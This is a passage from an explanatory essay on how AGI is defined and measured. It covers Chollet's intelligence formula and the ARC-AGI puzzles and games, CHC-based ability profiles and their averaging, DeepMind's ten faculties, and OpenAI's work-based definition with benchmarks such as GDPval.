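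Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all agents on one universal scale. He argues that human intelligence is general only in the way that physical fitness is. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but is not fit for the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore measures intelligence only over a chosen scope of tasks, and recommends tasks that matter to people. Someone still has to choose the scope, as with Legg and Hutter's reference machine, but here the choice is explicit. He intends his definition to guide research and does not present it as the only correct one.

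### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet's formula defines its terms relative to the shortest program that solves a task to a chosen standard. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system in effect contains before training. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing a great deal about other subjects barely lowers a system's score. *Experience* is the relevant information in training that is still new to the system when it arrives. If a lesson is repeated a hundred times, all hundred rounds count for a slow learner that needs them, but only the first ten count for a fast learner that has absorbed the lesson by then.

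*Generalization difficulty* depends on how far the test departs from the training. Suppose a programmer has a copy of the system from before training, along with the shortest program that handles every training case perfectly. The difficulty is the share of the test solution that the programmer would still have to write. It is zero if the training cases already determine the full solution.

Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true", so one of the simplest rules that fits is that positive numbers are true. When −0.1 also turns out to be true, that rule fails, but a program that kept both original points and copied the label of the nearer one succeeds. Legg and Hutter's weights favor agents that pick the simplest explanation of the past. Chollet worries that such an agent discards information it will need later.

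Each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the total, where value is the importance that the tester gives to the task. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, and averages over all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose three programs take up the same unfamiliar card game, and all end up winning 80% of their games. The quick learner needs 50 games to reach that rate, and the slow learner needs 5,000. The third program starts with a nearly complete strategy from its developers. The numbers below are invented, with a value of 1 throughout.

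| | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| Ready-made strategy | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The three programs would tie on an ordinary leaderboard. Under Chollet's formula, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one, at least at this game. The third program comes last even though it had hardly any practice, because its developers left almost nothing for it to learn.

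Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. The choice of reference machine probably affects them less than it affects that formula, because ten extra bits lengthen a 1,000-bit solution by only 1%.

### The puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed a test meant to keep priors and experience low for everyone who takes it, instead of estimating the formula. He named it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and draw the result exactly. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. In another, a diagonal line has to bounce off a red obstacle. The puzzles contain no words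 or pictures of familiar things. They assume only what some psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic notions of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with.

The original set had 1,000 puzzles, including 200 that were secret. Most are handmade, because Chollet feared that somebody could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The AIQ test carries that risk because it generates its tasks with a program to avoid relying on a fixed stock.

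The score is the share of puzzles solved, which is a measure of skill. It reflects intelligence as Chollet defines it only as long as nobody has trained for this kind of puzzle. He said that he had not established what the test predicts about other abilities, and that it might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

The human baseline for these puzzles depends on who is tested. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the secret set scored 97% and 98%. But in an independent study quoted in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

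Machines improved slowly at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, gives the history. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train during the test itself. Bigger language models had helped little up to then, but progress sped up with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93% by early 2026, and since June ARC Prize's results page has listed several models at 98.5%.

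*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the format and made the puzzles harder, often by requiring several rules at once. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the older ones. At least two people solved each puzzle, and the average person solved 60%, while o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Nineteen months later, GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the foundation's yearly competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

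### The games: ARC-AGI-3

In 2019, Chollet suggested that a better test would be interactive and would measure how much feedback a system needs before it succeeds. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, partly follows this suggestion. It has 135 small games, played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it must find out what its moves do, guess what counts as winning, and plan accordingly. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

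For each level a model completes, the scorers divide the number of actions a typical human needed by the number the model used, and square the result. In the examples in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the human needed 10 actions, so a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap limits the credit for any single shortcut. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, or use its own tools, without losing points.

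The "typical human" is the median player among those who completed the level. For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize paid 458 members of the public to play games they had never seen, usually with ten or more people per game. Each game was beaten by at least two people, which is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of them. But in the published figures for the 25 public games, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and 12 of the 14 people who tried one game failed to beat it. A model that matches the baseline on every level of every game therefore does better than most people in the study.

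At launch, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results, each with a different *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only its own written notes, and it scored 62.7%. With a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. In another adapter run, at the highest effort setting, Astra scored 98.6%. In that run it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.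 Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it in November, according to Faisal.

Astra scores 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and ARC Prize reports both. OpenAI had reported a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retain the model's reasoning and condense histories. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness puts every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with it.

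Chollet's point about the engineer applies when a model uses software that people have designed specifically for these games, because some of the intelligence belongs to the people who worked out how to play. One such harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%.

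### What Astra's score means

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast of AGI forward, and that OpenAI speaks of an "AGI era". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and asked how robust the ability is.

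ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that machines would still need far more actions than people once they could finish the games. Astra needed fewer, so it was not winning by trying every possible action.

A high-scoring model could still have relied on familiarity with similar puzzles. The foundation believes that this happened with the older puzzles, whether or not any company intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. A new puzzle will then usually resemble ones the model has trained on. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colors, but its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's color code.

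ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because only 25 games are public and the secret ones deliberately use different mechanics. But a company could still build thousands of small puzzle games of its own, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI did. The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months could reflect a real advance in learning, a great deal of relevant practice, or quite possibly both.

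The cost of the runs is a weaker objection. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each win. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. Chollet's formula, however, includes information but not money, energy or computing time, which he discussed as optional additions. The price is also falling. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for the games, running for nine hours on a single graphics card.

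The amount of training data matters more because the definition depends on it. Chollet wanted a test that a system could pass with about as much practice as a human gets, and today's language models have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small model trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde leaves large language models out of the comparison and considers the benchmark still unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data.

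One reply is that evolution gave people their own pretraining. Chollet anticipated this, arguing that evolution writes information into genes very slowly, so inborn knowledge must be modest, and that people share most of it with other animals. A better reply is that his formula counts only relevant knowledge. The novels in Astra's training data don't lower its measured intelligence if they don't help with a game about sliding blocks, though thousands of practice games would lower it a lot.

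How much the data counts against Astra also depends on what we treat as the learner. In Chollet's examples from 2019, the intelligent system is the algorithm that trains a neural network, and the finished network is its product. On that reading, the learner is OpenAI's whole training process, which is much less efficient than a child. But Astra also learns during a game, without any change to its network, and does so more efficiently than the people in the study. If Astra itself is the learner, its training becomes part of its priors, which nobody has measured.

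Chollet divides by both priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience. Astra now needs less experience inside a new game than typical human players do. This is part of the property he defined, and no model had it a few months earlier. It is unknown whether Astra also matches people once its priors are counted, and ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle that question.

The tests may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. There is some evidence that the tests measure something broader. ARC-AGI-1 singled out the first reasoning models in late 2024, before they became widely used programming tools. The ARC Prize team also thinks that this year's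 mathematical proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the abilities that the games require. But these examples come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and the foundation says that reasoning models do best in such fields.

ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test what the organizers call the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. That fits the foundation's stated aim of measuring whatever gap remains between machines and people, but it fits Chollet's 2019 definition less well. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few moves is a different ability from coming up with something nobody has thought of, so a machine could score highly by Chollet's formula and still fail the new test.

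## Intelligence as the range of human mental abilities

Human minds do many things well besides learning fast and having new ideas, so some researchers have stopped looking for one essential ability. They argue that a machine should count as generally intelligent when it matches people across the full range of human mental abilities, because humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts.

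The term AGI has implied a comparison with people from the beginning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. The formula Legg developed with Hutter makes no reference to people, but he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind now judge real systems by human abilities.

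### From the Turing test to levels of AGI

The best-known test that compares machines with humans is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, the judges did so less than half the time.

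This did not settle whether GPT-4.5 was as intelligent as a person. The judges could ask about anything, but they could not check many abilities in five minutes, and the importance of the persona suggests that style strongly influenced their verdicts. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the imitation game with many later proposals, including one that requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

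*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaced the single pass mark with a grid of generality and performance. A narrow system does one task or a fixed set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems do at least as well as 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentages cover only people with the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared with that of people fluent in English.

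Deep Blue is a narrow Virtuoso system on this grid. The ChatGPT of 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple code but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. A general system is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find it useful to separate performance from generality, but they object that this leaves open which tasks should count. "Most tasks" is as vague as "most professions" was in the survey of experts, and making it exact would require a list of the tasks that count.

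### Ten abilities with ten points each

Psychologists have such a list. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the science of mental testing already has a definition of general intelligence. Boring noted that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that scores on some tests are especially closely correlated. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind such correlations. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory organizes over a century of this work into three layers. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and at the bottom are more than 80 narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. The version in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has 16 broad abilities, some of them physical or sensory, such as smell and touch.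 By the 2000s, test makers had used CHC theory to revise almost all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this map to define AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, as well as Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The paper leaves out the physical abilities, groups the rest under ten headings, and gives each heading ten points, so that a score of 100% means AGI. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

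| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper could know that the chips in a can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
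| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each heading covers narrower abilities that are scored separately. Under on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know. It lost two of the four points for induction and the single point for adaptation, which covers tasks such as sorting cards by a hidden rule when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". Under retrieval, four of the ten points are for not making things up. For example, a model asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign should answer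 that he never fought there. Neither model earned any of those four points.

The definition is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its models on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models, and nobody seems to have published a score for a newer one. This matters because, after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold. Astra would probably score well above 57%, since the ARC-AGI-3 games require the induction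 and adaptation that GPT-5 lacked. Its score for long-term memory storage is much harder to guess.

That ability is also the main uncertainty in forecasts of the score. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that most of the remaining gaps need only ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The essay *Continual Learning* objects that two zeros in a row give forecasters no trend to extend. This is a good reason to doubt any precise date but a poor reason to expect slow progress, because GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing, and GPT-5 scored 7, 4 and 6.

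### One profile, several averages

Adding ten scores out of ten gives the same number as averaging ten percentages, and either way a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead. A machine with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90% but forget each day's work by the next morning. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

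Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing how the total is calculated. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so he considers averages that are lower when scores are uneven. One is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. The minimum is stricter because it counts only the lowest score.

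GPT-5's scores, in percent and in the order of the table above, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The next table shows the result of applying each rule to these scores, and the result when only the zero for long-term memory storage is changed.

| Score for long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| One millionth of full marks | 57% | 15% | almost 0% |
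| 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

The second row is included because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number to keep the geometric mean from becoming zero. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, slightly more than the 15% here because he starts from a total of 58%. His result depends almost entirely on the size of the tiny number. No test could distinguish a memory score of one millionth from a score of zero, but that difference raises the geometric mean from 0% to 15%.

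Fourati proposes averaging the results over a continuous range of rules instead of choosing one. The range runs from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. He considers 24% more realistic than 58% partly because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to match, and later models have scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

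The strict averages also depend on how finely the list divides mental abilities. CHC theory has sometimes treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, as in the 16-item version above. If a grader merges them, GPT-5 gets 20% for the combined ability, and there are nine scores instead of ten. The arithmetic mean rises from 57% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%. Splitting an ability has the opposite effect. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all the narrow abilities count equally.

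Whether a strict average is right depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how programmers get around a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it an entire codebase at once, so that it uses that input instead. They call this a "capability contortion" and say it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This suggests that one ability can partly substitute for another, which neither an arithmetic mean nor a minimum represents well.

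Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953 and needed care for the rest of his life, but he still scored above average on an IQ test. Taking the minimum across his abilities would put his intelligence near zero, which doesn't match how people use the word. Fourati's averages seem better suited to judging whether a machine could manage without help than to measuring its intelligence.

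### DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework by Burnell and colleagues, which DeepMind published in March 2026, has ten faculties and no total score. It draws on psychology and neuroscience generally and does not follow the CHC list. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Each faculty describes what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

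Their test protocol has three stages. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An outside party should check the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperformed in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack such a robust comparison with people. In that one, for example, a grader can award GPT-5 nine points for general knowledge without asking any well-educated adults the same questions.

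By this standard, a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would do well in many settings. Even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further checks, because no sample covers everything people can do.

Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, the proportion would be about one in eleven. Most people in the sample would therefore fail the standard for a well-rounded machine. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also sets a standard that most people would fail, since they say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not just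 anyone with a college degree.

Fletcher and Khan point out that most definitions of AGI raise the question of which human the machine has to match. It could be the best person at each task, an average person, someone picked at random, or humanity as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a single, very capable generalist and rule out the combined knowledge of all experts. The machine should likewise be a single system. AGI Society gives an example from September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it, so the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do.

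DeepMind's framework has not yet been used to score any real system, and the paper's profiles are of imaginary ones. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and they are working with academics to fill these gaps.

### Why equal weights?

Even if every heading gets equal weight, how much an ability counts depends on how the list is divided into headings. Working memory, storage and retrieval are three of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so kinds of memory make up 30% of the score. DeepMind's list has one faculty for memory and puts working memory under executive functions. Speed is worth 10% in *A Definition of AGI*, but DeepMind's list does not count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure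 it separately. Learning has its own heading only in DeepMind's list, and mathematics only in *A Definition of AGI*.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but its formula for generality gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and splits the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A machine with perfect cognitive abilities but no body would score 50% by this formula, while Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI.

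They defend equal weights because these reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. Their approach has another advantage. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes, the set of abilities comes from a theory that the people making claims about AGI cannot revise, so a company that wanted to declare AGI early could not simply drop long-term memory from the set. The same paper adds, however, that adapting the tests, setting the weights, choosing the memory conditions and combining the scores still require discretion, and each can affect the verdict.

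GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do determine how far GPT-5 was from 100%, and claims that a model is "halfway to AGI" are about that distance.

### Do human tests work on machines?

A test measures the same thing in two groups only if members of either group with the same ability are equally likely to get each question right. Psychologists worry about this when they translate an IQ test for another country, and the worry is greater with machines. Repeating a list of digits in reverse tests how much a person can hold in mind, but a language model usually has the list in its input throughout, so its task is closer to reading the digits off a page. Written text raises a similar problem, because people take it in through their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives it directly, in a way that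 has no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on paper.

Psychologists can also use human test scores to infer abilities they have not tested, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is why a two-hour IQ test can support conclusions about a person's mental abilities as a whole. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, a combination that is very rare in people without brain damage. A good score on one test is therefore much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably reply that they test the narrow abilities one by one so that they do not have to infer them. But this works only if each test measures the intended ability in a machine, and the problem with the digits arises here too.

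Some researchers would test AI with methods used to study other minds. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and proposes studying it the way psychologists study babies and animals, who cannot explain how they reached an answer. One cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. The horse had been reacting to tiny movements that people made when it reached the right number.

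Pfungst found this out by changing the conditions so that arithmetic would still help but the cues would not. Testers can do something similar with a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, or substituting similar ones, to catch models that were trained on the test. DeepMind's private tasks and varied formats serve the same purpose. These precautions address shortcuts, but they do not show that success without shortcuts means the same thing in a machine as in a person.

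DeepMind's framework offers a more basic defense, because it defines faculties by results. By that definition, a machine that can tell you what you discussed yesterday remembers it, however it stores the information. This defense is convincing when the task matters in itself, but less so when the task stands in for something else. Psychologists ask people to recite digits in reverse because it helps predict how well they reason and learn, even though hardly anyone needs to do it in daily life. Experiments are needed to find out whether the exercise predicts anything similar in machines, and Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish how the faculties relate to practical performance.

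Defining abilities by results also leads to a disagreement about tools. Suppose an assistant saves notes on every conversation and searches them before it answers. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and its parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that, by this standard, a person would become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A history quiz would also stop testing memory if the system could search the internet. They would settle such cases test by test, requiring only that the human participants get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and regard search as another contortion that hides a missing ability. The note-taking assistant could therefore score well on memory under the first scheme and badly under the second, even if it gave the same answers.

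### What the human list leaves out

Burnell and colleagues note that AI systems already have some abilities people lack, such as perceiving distances with lasers and producing images directly. They expect more to appear and say that later versions of the list will have to include them. The current list could therefore underrate a machine whose strengths are unlike ours. Legg and Hutter's definition was meant to avoid this problem, which defenders of a human list knowingly accept. They can reply that a machine's nonhuman strengths do not make up for its weaknesses in human abilities. If the question is whether a machine matches the generality of human intelligence, one serious gap is enough to show that it does not.

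A score based on a list of human abilities also has a maximum. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so later models that have proved famous open conjectures could not score any higher. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this limit, because their definition concerns reaching the human level. They have separate terms for machines that go beyond that level or that could carry out AI research on their own.

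Both schemes cover what a system can do but not what it tends to do. A machine could have every ability on either list and still be reckless or dishonest, and Burnell and colleagues want separate tests for such tendencies. They also leave creativity off their list as a separate faculty because judgments of quality are so subjective, although they include some of the mental processes behind it. Neither profile replaces testing a system in the setting where people will use it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, because it covers general mental abilities and not the specialized know-how that employers pay for.

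## Intelligence as the ability to do human work

Employers pay for finished work, and many people would define the goal of AI research by that work rather than the abilities behind it. They argue that the results will affect society however the machine produces them. If a program can keep a company's accounts and draft its contracts, jobs and wages will change, even if the program has nothing resembling human working memory. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program needs to know how often each misses a tumor, and it can measure that without a theory of intelligence.

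This approach can also use wages to weight different tasks. A critic can call Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine arbitrary, or Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to weight ten abilities equally. Wages are less arbitrary because they reflect what people pay for an hour of bookkeeping or surgery. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, this approach gives full credit to a machine that works in ways no human would.

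But doing work is not obviously the same as being intelligent. Farming once occupied most people, and a combine harvester does much of their work far better than they did, yet nobody calls it intelligent. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reply based on calculators. When they replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people learned other jobs, which the calculators could not learn. A machine that could do all of today's remote work, without having overfitted to it, would probably have general abilities and could also learn the jobs people moved to next. This is plausible, but it is less convincing for a machine that does only most remote work, since the remaining jobs might be the ones that require general abilities.

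### OpenAI's definition and its undecided terms

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence, this one has a property and a vague threshold but no resolution criterion. Each of its main terms also allows several readings.

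OpenAI does not specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can have, or how long it has to manage without any. Suppose a program prepares a hundred tax returns overnight, and in the morning an accountant checks them all and corrects five. The program could be called a tool because nobody would send out its returns unchecked, but firms check the work of junior accountants too. The plural "systems" also allows a collection of specialized programs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require a single machine.

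The word "outperform" doesn't specify which human the machine is compared with, a gap shared by most definitions of AGI. It also needs a standard, such as quality, speed or cost. If a translation program does slightly worse work than a professional for a thousandth of the price, many customers would say it outperforms the professional, but a literary publisher would not.

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. In an economy of 10 lawyers who earn $200,000 each and 30 care workers who earn $30,000 each, a machine that outperforms only the lawyers covers a quarter of the jobs but 69% of the wages.

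"Economically valuable" is the hardest term to define because machines change prices. Once a program translates documents for almost nothing, translation makes up very little of the economy's value, and the valuable work that remains is whatever machines still do badly. A machine could keep improving and never reach "most". To avoid this, someone has to fix the list of jobs and their prices at a particular date. The term also seems to exclude unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and to include nursing and plumbing. The charter does not restrict the definition to computer work, although the main benchmarks cover only that.

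### Three tests of paid work

Three benchmarks try to measure directly how much paid work AI can do. OpenAI developed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues) uses freelance projects. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on work in professional software.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
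|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240 projects, mostly from freelancers | 1,490, based on completed professional projects |
| Human working time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Who or what judges | Experts in the same occupation | Trained evaluators taking the client's view | Mostly scripts |
| Best published score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 24% (June 2026) |

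OpenAI's GDPval covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations that account for the most wages, for a total of 44 across all sectors. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet. Other experts compare the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

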